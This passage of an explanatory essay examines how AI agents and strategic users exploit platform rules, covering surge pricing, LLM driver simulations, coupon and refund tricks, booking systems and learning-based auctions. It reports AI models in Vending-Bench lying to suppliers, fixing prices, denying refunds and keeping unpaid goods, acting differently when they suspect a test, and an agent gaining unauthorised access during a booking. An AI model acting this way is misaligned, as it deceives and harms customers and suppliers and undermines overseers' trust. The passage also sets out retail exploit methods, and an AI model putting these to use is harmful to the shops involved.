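Doubled fares give a driver a reason to refuse the short request. If a 60-minute request arrives five minutes later, while the surge is still on, she earns $120 in 65 minutes instead of $75. With the flat bonus, the same wait would leave her with $80 instead of $85. Outside a surge, multiplied fares give drivers a reason to refuse long trips, because they may miss the next surge. Refusals leave riders waiting and pass the less profitable trips to less strategic drivers.

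The flat bonus works perfectly in this example because the surge ends before the short trip does. If the surge lasted the whole hour, six 10-minute trips would earn $180 with the bonus, compared with $80 for the long trip, and drivers would start refusing long trips instead. The ideal payment depends on how long surges last. Garg and Nazerzadeh derive a formula for the payment that makes accepting every trip the most profitable choice for a driver. They show that a flat bonus usually comes closer to that payment than multiplied fares do. Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber, which used the analysis when it switched drivers to a mostly flat bonus.

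This resembles strategy-proofness, but the driver in the model cannot influence when a surge begins. The flat bonus therefore removes drivers' reason to be selective about trips, but not their reason to log off to start a surge.

### The duty to disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers automated systems that affect people's earnings, including the price of individual jobs. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters such a system uses, their relative importance, and how the worker's behaviour influences the decisions. The explanation must be in writing and in "clear and plain language". Workers must receive it by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. The duty also covers self-employed drivers.

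Article 9 does not explicitly require platforms to disclose formulas. A platform might have to say that fares rise when few drivers are available and that it doesn't count offline drivers, but not how much fares rise. The drivers at Reagan airport already knew this. Disclosure probably matters more for rules that are harder to observe, such as how a platform decides where to send idle drivers.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already implemented parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave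 Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and the European Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Most drivers in the EU will have to wait for the explanations until their countries write the directive into law.

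### Drivers who let a language model decide

*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated what could happen once drivers have AI agents. A language model made each driver's decisions, with the sole goal of maximising that driver's net income. It could accept or reject passengers, wait, or drive to another zone unpaid. The platform also offered to pay idle drivers to move to zones that needed them. In one condition, the model's instructions included six paragraphs explaining the platform's rules. The other condition omitted those paragraphs, but the model still received information on fares, demand, driving costs and the value of each offer.

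The platform used one of two policies to decide where to send idle drivers. The reactive policy sent one driver to a zone for each ride request that had recently gone unserved there. The anticipatory policy forecast demand for the next half hour and paid a driver to move only if the expected commission exceeded the payment.

The first experiment had ten drivers and three zones in a line. Wang and Fielbaum ran it with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Jev, a much cheaper model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a fixed list of options. Both correctly answered every question in a test of the rules. When they had the rules, both models made fewer unpaid moves, earned more for their drivers and served more passengers, whichever policy the platform used.

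Disclosure had a less predictable effect on the platform's profit. Under the reactive policy, it lowered profit by 15 per cent with Jev and raised it by 48 per cent with Haiku. Profit was highest when each driver made about ten unpaid moves. Up to that point, the moves made up for the policy's slow response, but further moves took drivers away from passengers. When they couldn't read the rules, Jev drivers made about nine unpaid moves each and Haiku drivers made 15. Disclosure reduced both numbers, which took Jev further below ten and brought Haiku close to it.

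The second experiment put 500 drivers on Manhattan's road network, with about 52,000 ride requests sampled from the taxi records of one Wednesday in March 2016. It used only Jev because of the cost.

| Manhattan, 500 drivers | Reactive, no rules | Reactive, rules disclosed | Anticipatory, no rules | Anticipatory, rules disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid moves accepted | 22% | 75% | 19% | 73% |
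| Platform's payments for moves, per driver per day | $16.01 | $22.88 | $4.15 | $5.39 |
| Unpaid moves per driver per day | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Platform's daily profit | $148,040 | $142,620 | $150,960 | $151,290 |
| Effect of disclosure on a driver's daily income | | −$2.80 | | +$4.70 |

Disclosure cut the agents' refusals of paid moves from about 80 per cent to about 25 per cent under both policies. The agents almost never turned down a passenger. The platform lost 3.7 per cent of its profit under the reactive policy and nothing under the anticipatory one.

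The reactive policy had worked well because the agents misunderstood it. Without access to the rules, they declined most of the offers, but many then drove unpaid to the zones where the platform wanted them. Once they had the rules, they accepted the offers and were paid to move. The platform paid $3,430 a day more for moves, and its commission fell by $1,990. Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when few new requests were coming in but the policy was still sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening rush.

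The agents did what the platform had offered to pay for, so none of this was an exploit. The platform lost money because many of the moves weren't worth what it paid for them. Even then, it earned more than the $136,500 a day it made in simulations where every driver followed every instruction. The size of the loss is uncertain, because it comes from one simulated day and one language model, and in the smaller experiment the other model's response to the rules raised the platform's profit.

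### Why the agents became more compliant

Without the rules, an agent could see what an offer paid but not why the platform had made it. With them, it could read that the destination had lost requests or would probably need drivers. It could also read that an offer "always pays more than the drive costs" and that a driver who declined it would not get it back. Wang and Fielbaum conclude that drivers who understand the rules take the money they are offered.

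Self-interest may not fully explain the agents' compliance, because complying was not always profitable. Drivers who are paid to move can't pick up passengers on the way, as they could if they moved unpaid. Under the reactive policy, disclosure lowered the average driver's income slightly. When only 100 of the 500 drivers used agents, it lowered the income of those 100 by $13.70 a day. The agents may have given too much weight to the reassuring sentence about driving costs, but Wang and Fielbaum did not test the rules without it. A real platform would write its own explanation and could choose wording that makes agents more likely to accept its offers.

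The simulated rules were also quite detailed. Wang and Fielbaum aimed for the level of detail that Article 9 requires, with no formulas or numbers, but the Manhattan version states that an offer pays a quarter of the destination's fare per kilometre. A platform that disclosed less might see a smaller change.

### Who loses when only some drivers have an agent

In further simulations, 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers used agents, and the rest followed every instruction. The table shows how, with the rules disclosed, each group's daily income differed from drivers' income in a market where everyone complied.

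| Drivers with agents | Policy | Drivers with agents | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Reactive | +$7.10 | −$2.70 |
| 250 | Reactive | +$5.90 | −$6.50 |
| 100 | Anticipatory | +$90.40 | +$2.70 |
| 250 | Anticipatory | +$72.90 | +$2.20 |

Under the reactive policy, drivers without agents lost about as much as drivers with agents gained, at most about 1 per cent of a day's income. Under the anticipatory policy, drivers with agents left quiet zones where compliant drivers sat waiting, and served passengers whom the platform would otherwise have lost. Each unpaid move added between 0.8 and 1.4 trips to the market as a whole, compared with less than 0.3 under the reactive policy. The advantage of having an agent shrank as more drivers used one, because they were competing for the same unserved passengers.

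Even under the anticipatory policy, disclosing the rules sometimes reduced the other drivers' gains. With 250 agents, those drivers gained $9.60 a day when the agents did not have the rules and $2.20 when the agents had them.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much an agent is worth. The drivers without one accepted every trip and moved only when the platform told them to, whereas real drivers already choose where to wait and which requests to refuse. But Jev cost about 23 cents per thousand decisions, or a few cents a day per driver, so even a small advantage would pay for it.

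### No memory and no way to log off

The agents could not go offline, so the simulations did not test the exploit from Reagan airport. Their only memory was the last half hour of history in their instructions, and they could not message each other. Wang and Fielbaum therefore treat the results as a lower bound on collusion, since agents in other research kept prices high when they could keep notes. The simulated riders also never gave up because of a high fare, although losing riders this way is one of the main risks for drivers who log off.

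The ten-driver experiment did include a weaker way of raising fares. A driver who rejected a passenger no longer counted as available in the zone, which could raise the next fare. This was in the disclosed rules, but the agents almost never tried it. A driver acting alone had little reason to, because rejecting a passenger sent her to the back of the queue, while every driver in the zone could benefit from the higher fare. Agents that could agree to take turns rejecting passengers might have behaved differently.

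Identical agents may also act together without an agreement. Wang and Fielbaum measured how much more often drivers in the same zone made the same move than they would by chance. The excess was small over the whole day, but at 8 p.m. disclosure raised it from 9 to 19 percentage points under the reactive policy and to 23 under the anticipatory one. Part of the increase may only reflect agents moving more at that hour. If such agents could log off, many copies of one model might do so together because they had read the same rule and seen the same fare.

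The directive could also make it easier for drivers to coordinate. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it requires platforms to give workers a private channel for communicating and organising. It also bars platforms from using automated systems to process workers' private conversations. These are sensible protections for people who want to discuss their pay or join a union, but they also mean that a platform that saw 50 drivers go offline and return within the same two minutes could not scan the messages in which they arranged it.

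## What happens to promotions, refunds and ratings in online retail?

Customers of an online shop can wait for a better offer, register under another email address, and return goods after receiving a discount for buying them. Shops allow this because honest customers like the flexibility, but it also gives an agent more actions to combine than the simulated drivers had in Wang and Fielbaum's study. Those drivers could not log off, open a second account or undo a trip after collecting the fare.

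### Coupons and sign-up offers

Shops use sign-up offers to win new customers, but they can only tell whether an account is new. Similarly, coupons are meant for people who wouldn't have paid full price, but the checkout software only checks whether the code is valid. An agent can therefore search for combinations of codes, purchase times and accounts that produce discounts the shop didn't intend.

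Suppose a shop has ten active promotional codes and accepts up to three per purchase. The order in which the shop applies them can change the price. A $100 basket costs $60 if a 20 per cent discount comes before a $20 coupon, and $64 if it comes after. There are 820 possible sequences of one to three codes, too many for most people to try. An agent can try them all at almost no cost if the checkout shows the new total before the customer pays.

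Some shops email a discount to customers who leave a basket unpaid. An agent could leave every basket unpaid for a day to trigger the offer, so the discount would go to people who were going to buy anyway. An agent can also use extra accounts to get round a cap on redemptions.

Some exploits combine two rules. Suppose a shop takes $30 off orders of $100 or more. A customer who wants a $40 lamp adds a $60 coat, pays $70 and returns the coat.

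| How the shop calculates the refund | Refund | Final price of the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The coat's full price | $60 | $10 |
| The coat's share of the discounted total | $42 | $28 |
| The coat's full price minus the discount, because the order no longer qualifies | $30 | $40 |

Only the last method removes the gain. It also costs an honest customer $30 if the coat didn't fit, so a shop may choose one of the others.

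It is hard to say how common any of this is. Most published figures on coupon abuse come from companies that sell fraud-prevention software. These companies benefit from large estimates, and their clients are probably shops that already had a reason to worry. An estimate also depends on whether it counts opening a second account as abuse even when the shop's terms allow it. These figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is, and even weaker evidence of how much of it involves AI agents. A shop could learn more by applying the strictest refund method to a random half of its customers and comparing how often each half returns goods bought to reach a threshold.

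### Refunds

Online shops give refunds based on a customer's report that a product was faulty or unwanted. If the item is cheap, the shop may let the customer keep it because return postage would cost more than the item is worth. A false report would be fraud, but an agent that handled thousands of genuine complaints could learn which reasons and amounts lead to a refund without a return, and then use that knowledge to choose what to buy.

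The evidence about agents acting as sellers is more detailed. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year, and scores it on its final bank balance. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it and some customers demand refunds, according to a summary of the test by the research group Epoch AI, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. The instructions have told models to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance.

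A model that skips refunds ends the year with more money. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, skipped a $3.50 refund, according to Inc., a business magazine. The unofficial site Claude World quotes the model's year-end reflection, in which it praised refund avoidance for saving "hundreds of dollars over the year". The model also told a supplier that it bought only from them, although it had ordered from competitors, and received a 40 per cent price cut.

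Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes false refund claims and price cartels as a trend among Claude models that included Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, which it tested in May, but the model still fixed prices. In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after an agreement with rivals. It also made less money than Opus 4.7. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, possibly in part because it didn't lie. Honesty doesn't explain why it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, or why it often left its machine mostly empty.

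The next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse still. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it told a supplier about a lower competing quote that did not exist. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later pursued it as "market stabilization".

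### Price agreements made and broken

In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the Arena. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, as Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine, so undercutting the agreed price was very profitable. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller at $2.14 earns 64 cents per customer as long as the others stay at $2.15. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 then matched the lower price. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Management always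 replied that it might or might not act on a report, and it never intervened.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 abandoned one deal without telling its partner, Kimi K3, for a week, TechFeed reports. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved them. Over six Arena games, it paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

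By September the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three new models colluded, but all of them lied to suppliers. The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to offer. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

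The table shows average balances from the solo test, next to conduct in both versions.

| Model | Conduct | Solo balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds, formed cartels | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refund requests, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor and undercut it, but paid refunds | $9,619 |
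| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, hid duplicate shipments | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times | $9,235 |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.5 also quoted real prices to suppliers, never accepted an offer to collude, and beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April. A model can therefore do well in the simulation without cheating, although the false quote in the soda example did save 35 cents a can. Comparing these models doesn't show whether honesty reduces earnings, because they also differ in business skill. To measure that, Andon Labs would have to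 run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest.

Few of these acts are exploits in the sense used so far. An invented quote is a false statement of fact, a price floor agreed by email is collusion, and keeping goods without paying is closer to theft. Ignoring a refund request is the closest to an exploit, because the simulation let the seller decide whether to pay and added every unpaid refund to the seller's score. In a real shop, the customer could leave a bad review or ask the card company to reverse the charge.

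### Do the models know it is a simulation?

The models often know they are in a simulation, and they sometimes give this as a reason to misbehave. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that reasons like this might treat real customers better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a test from a real business, according to TechFeed. His reply is fair, because a model that mistook a real shop for a test would do real harm.

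Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it thought collusion was "probably against the rules". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the first line of its instructions identified the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and they concern a different kind of task.

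Awareness of being tested can affect business decisions too. When Andon Labs tested Fable 5.2 in November, the model recalled details from the paper on the benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. So the simulations could overstate or understate how often agents would cheat real customers, and the direction may differ between models.

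Andon Labs has since tested agents on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 per company. The rules required easy refunds. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 companies lost money over the 77 hours and that Astra's five sold nothing. With so few sales, the test provides little evidence of how these agents treat customers who want refunds.

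### Sellers who plan their exit

A rating system rewards sellers for satisfying customers by bringing them future sales, so a seller who is about to leave has little reason to satisfy customers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cabral and Hortaçsu which found that negative feedback on eBay rose by 44 per cent before sellers left the site. Some of those sellers may have left because business was already going badly, rather than cheated because they planned to leave.

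Lei and colleagues built a simulated marketplace to see whether language-model sellers would exploit such weaknesses without being told to. In each of five runs, ten sellers and ten buyers, all copies of the 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. The price depended on the advertised quality, and buyers discovered the real quality only after paying. A seller therefore earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale, $1 on an honest low-quality sale, and $6 on a low-quality product advertised as high quality. Buyers then gave a thumbs up or down.

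To measure intent, the researchers put structured questions to the sellers before they acted and checked the answers for plans to exploit five weaknesses.

| Weakness | How a seller can use it | Intent detected |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat when few or no future sales remain | 100% |
| Re-entry | Abandon a bad record and start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Cheat before buyers have any record to consult | 43.4% |
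| Value imbalance | Build a reputation on cheap sales and cheat on expensive ones | 23.2% |
| Rating lag | Cheat while recent bad ratings are not yet visible | 16.2% |

Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game. Lei and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of rational exploitation, because the sellers concentrated on weaknesses where detection would hurt them least. However, asking about a weakness can suggest exploiting it, and cheating in the last round is the textbook answer for a game with a known end. The instructions also gave the sellers the number of rounds and allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of the real one.

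The sellers' behaviour was much milder than their answers. On average, they misdescribed the product in 46 of the 357 sales in a run, about 13 per cent. From the second round onward, the ten sellers together offered between 10 and 13 low-quality products per round, some of them honestly labelled. They would have offered 90 in the last round if all ten had spent their whole budget on cheating. The answers are therefore good evidence that the model can identify the weakness, but weak evidence that it will exploit it.

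The ratings in this market also had no effect on sales. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's record. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller who cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale from the first round. The GPT-4o sellers were fairly honest even though cheating wouldn't have reduced their sales, but they didn't know this, since their instructions said that some products might not sell. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have cheated less if bad ratings had driven customers away.

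### Guarantees backed by money

In a second version of the market, a seller could back a claim of high quality by depositing $8. A buyer who suspected a false claim could challenge it for $1. If the claim was false, the buyer received the deposit, and the seller's $6 gain became a $2 loss. An honest seller got the deposit back. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating on a guaranteed product earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when p is above 1/4. Sellers still risk the full deposit in the last round, when they have less to lose from a bad rating.

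| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Misdescribed sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The large improvement helped both buyers and sellers because sellers switched to better products. Incentives alone don't explain it, because the guarantee was optional and buyers still bought everything. A seller could have misdescribed a product, offered no guarantee and kept the full $6. The sellers may have responded to the new rules' emphasis on honesty, or wrongly expected buyers to avoid products without a guarantee. The deposit would have a stronger effect if buyers refused expensive products without a guarantee.

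Lei and colleagues also sent the sellers messages about rising platform fees, debts or a price war. With guarantees, misdescribed sales fell to zero under fee pressure and to one per run under debt, but only to 8 in the price war, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. Oddly, the sellers cheated far less under all three kinds of pressure than in the original market with ratings only. These runs also let sellers communicate, which the original market did not, so it is unclear whether the messages or the communication reduced the cheating.

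A guarantee of this kind requires a buyer who can tell after the sale whether the claim was true. Someone who takes a car to a mechanic often can't tell whether it needed the expensive repair. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses GPT-5.1 to simulate such a market with four experts and four customers. Each customer had either a small problem that needed a $2 treatment or a big one that needed a $6 treatment. The experts knew which problem each customer had, and they could sell the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem, or charge for the expensive treatment and provide the cheap one.

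When each market ran only once, most customers stayed away and trade largely broke down. All the customers came back when liability rules required experts to solve their problems. The simulation's design partly guaranteed this result, because a liable expert could not leave a problem unsolved. Experts could still overcharge. Telling them to care about total welfare or fairness nearly eliminated fraud, so instructions can matter as much as rules.

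In markets that ran for 16 rounds, most customers returned even without liability because prices fell, but the experts continued to cheat them. In half of these markets, customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, but this had small and inconsistent effects on honesty. Erlei and Meub found that customers looked at the price and ignored what the expert stood to gain from each treatment. Customers' private memories were also a much weaker check on cheating than a public rating that warns everyone else. Even so, as with the guarantees in Lei and colleagues' market, customers did better when a false or incomplete service had consequences within the same transaction.

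### Bookings when places run out

A gym, restaurant or clinic with limited places usually gives them to whoever asks first and lets people cancel for free until a deadline. The rule is meant to fill the places with people who will come. An agent can search for the moment bookings open, watch for cancellations, and hold several places until its user decides.

Suppose 100 gym members each want to attend one class a week, and there are five classes with 20 places each, enough for everyone. Ten members let their agents book all five classes and cancel four just before the deadline. The agents' bookings take up 50 places, leaving 50 for the other 90 members. The cancellations then free 40 places, enough for the 40 members who missed out, but only if those members notice in time and can still come. A late-cancellation fee would not stop this, because the agents cancel on time. The gym could instead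 allow each member only one open booking, which would help as long as it can recognise members with several accounts.

Once a class is full, no permitted sequence of bookings will secure a place until somebody cancels, so an agent that keeps trying may break the rules. In August 2026, an agent booking a fitness class went from exploiting a rule to gaining unauthorised access. This also happened in a later controlled test.

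OpenAI has tested for this kind of behaviour more generally by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to use. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards of the public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the drop is large enough to suggest that greater ability doesn't make the behaviour unavoidable. A gym still can't rely on every member using a model that stays within its permissions, and rewriting its cancellation policy wouldn't stop an agent that ignores the policy. The gym's booking system has to check that each request comes from someone with permission to make it.

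## What happens when the rule is itself an algorithm that learns?

Most of the rules described so far stayed the same until a person rewrote them. Even Timber Hill's quotes, which moved after every trade, followed a fixed formula. Some sellers now use programs that learn instead. These programs use customers' past behaviour to estimate what they will pay, and set the next price accordingly. Buyers can exploit this in a new way, by accepting a small loss today so that the program underestimates what they will pay and charges less tomorrow.

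### Refusing a price worth paying

Suppose a buyer values each of two items at $10. A program offers her one for $8 this week and will offer the other next week. If she accepts, the second item will also be $8. If she refuses, the program lowers its estimate of what she will pay and offers the second item for $4.

| | This week | Next week | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
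| She accepts both times | Pays $8 | Pays $8 | $4 | $16 |
| She refuses the first offer | Buys nothing | Pays $4 | $6 | $4 |

The seller cuts the price to reach people who would not pay $8, but the cut goes to a buyer who would have paid $8. Refusing is less attractive if she is impatient. If next week's gains are worth only a fraction d of this week's, she gets 2 + 2d by accepting and 6d by refusing, so refusing is better for her only when d is above one half. The seller could also discourage refusals by making smaller cuts. If a refusal lowered the price only to $7.50, she would gain $2.50 by refusing and $4 by accepting.

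In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied the same problem over many rounds. Their motivation was online advertising, where many auctions attract only one bidder and the price depends entirely on the reserve price, the lowest the seller will accept. They compared the seller's revenue with what the seller would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. The seller can bring the average shortfall per round down to zero only if the buyer discounts the future enough.

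The sum of her discount factors over all rounds measures her patience. If each round matters 1 per cent less to her than the one before, the sum never exceeds 100, however long the game lasts. If she doesn't discount at all, it equals the number of rounds. Amin and colleagues proved that, against some buyers, any pricing algorithm loses at least one-twelfth of this sum multiplied by the highest possible value of an item. For items worth up to $1, this minimum loss over a million rounds is about $8 if the buyer discounts by 1 per cent a round and about $83,000 if she doesn't discount.

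One pricing algorithm starts at the highest possible price and lowers it slightly after each refusal, by about 1 per cent in a game of 10,000 rounds. Another tests every price for many rounds before settling on the most profitable, so a buyer who wants to mislead it must first turn down many good purchases. Neither method works against a buyer with unlimited patience. She would answer honestly if the seller charged her random prices, because her answers would not affect later prices, but she would stop as soon as the seller used those answers to set a price.

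Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient in practice, since an ad is worth most just after someone has looked at the product. But a program that bids thousands of times a day has little reason to value the next minute less than this one, so it can probably wait through many refusals. *Learning in repeated auctions*, a survey by Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), also describes how strategic bidders can manipulate reserve prices that a seller learns from past bids.

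The incentive to refuse disappears if each buyer comes only once and prices depend only on earlier buyers, because a buyer who refused would lose the purchase and only later buyers would get the discount. A shopping agent with a million users could restore the incentive, since refusing on behalf of one user could lower the price for the others.

### Luring a bidder that learns

Sellers can exploit learning buyers too. Many automated bidders use no-regret algorithms. Regret is the difference between what a bidder earned and what it would have earned by making the single best bid every time, and a no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round toward zero. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller can still collect almost the full value of everything it sells if the buyer's algorithm is "mean-based". A mean-based algorithm almost never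 chooses a bid whose total earnings so far are clearly below those of another bid, and several standard no-regret algorithms fit this description.

In their example, a seller offers an item to a buyer's agent in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the rest. The best fixed price would earn the seller $300. Instead, the seller lets the agent bid either $1 or nothing. An agent that bids $1 gets the item free for the first 600 rounds and pays the full $1 after that.

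| Value of the item | Free items | Items bought for $1 | Buyer's net gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 300 | 100 | $0 | $100 |
| $0.50 | 150 | 150 | $0 | $150 |
| $1.00 | 150 | 150 | $150 | $150 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | $150 | $400 |

The agent keeps a separate record for each value. By round 600, bidding $1 for 50-cent items has earned it $75. Every later purchase loses 50 cents, but the balance doesn't reach zero until the last round, so bidding $1 never looks worse than staying out. For 25-cent items, the balance runs out at round 800 and the agent stops buying them. It has no regret, because no single bid would have done better for items of either value. But the buyer ends up with half of the $300 she would have gained at a fixed price of 25 cents. The seller can collect nearly all of the $600 the items are worth to the buyer by offering more possible bids and timing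 the free and expensive periods for each.

Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay $1 for something worth 50 cents seems foolish only because we know the seller's plan. An agent that sees prices jump can't tell whether the change is permanent.

A better learning rule removes the problem by also comparing the agent's results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. In the example, the agent would notice that its policy for 25-cent items stopped buying at round 800, and would stop buying 50-cent items then too. Against this agent, the seller can do no better than the best fixed price. Never bidding more than the item is worth is a simpler precaution, but it helps less because the seller can still start with a high reserve price and lower it over time, which earns the seller $350 in the example.

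The original result covers one seller and one buyer. Giving goods away for half the game is harder to justify when several bidders compete for them. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies auctions with several bidders and aims to design no-regret algorithms that an auctioneer cannot exploit. An advertiser therefore has reason to ask which learning rule its bidding software uses, especially if the company running the auction also supplies the software.

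### Misinforming one's own agent

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to her. But Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that if an agent bids for her, she may gain by lying to it about that value.

In a simulation, two agents bid using multiplicative weights, a common mean-based algorithm that shifts towards bids that would have earned more. One owner valued the item at $1 and the other at 50 cents. The agent with the higher value soon won almost every auction, as it should, but it paid about 27 cents on average instead of 50. Its rival lost whether it bid 10 cents or 50, so no feedback pushed its bids up to 50 cents, and they stayed spread between zero and 50 cents.

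Suppose an owner values the item at 40 cents and her rival values it at 50. If both tell their agents the truth, she always loses. If she tells her agent the item is worth $1, the agent wins almost every time at about 27 cents, and she gains about 13 cents per auction. The auction is still strategy-proof in each round, but she gains from lying because the lie changes what the rival's agent learns over many rounds.

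In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so honest bidding is normally a mistake. But owners who bid through learning agents have no reason to misreport to them what the item is worth. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if the bids of two mean-based agents stabilize, the agent with the higher value wins and pays about what the item is worth to the other. Owners therefore face the prices of an ideal second-price auction, where honest bidding is the best strategy. The proof does not establish that the bids will stabilize, although they did in the simulations.

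Auctioneers can lose even more if bidders can pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the owner with the highest value can use payments to steer the other agents towards bidding zero, which could leave the auctioneer with no revenue. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a partial remedy for the missing feedback, in which the auctioneer occasionally replaces the second-price auction with another format at random, and the agents eventually bid the values their owners reported.

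Owners can also harm themselves by lying. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises. Each firm tells its agent the cost of production. If one firm understates this cost, its agent produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The table sets each firm's profit under honest reports at $100.

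| Reports | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $100 | $100 |
| A understates its cost, B is honest | $112.50 | $56.25 |
| Both understate their costs | $72 | $72 |

Each firm has a reason to lie, yet both end up worse off, and customers pay 10 per cent less. In other settings, the auctioneer loses from the lies. When two bidders compete for two ad slots and pay their own bids, the auctioneer gets 31 per cent of the total value if the bidders report honestly, but only 11 per cent if they report strategically. An auctioneer therefore can't assume that a format that works well for people will work as well for their agents.

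### Pricing programs that learned to punish

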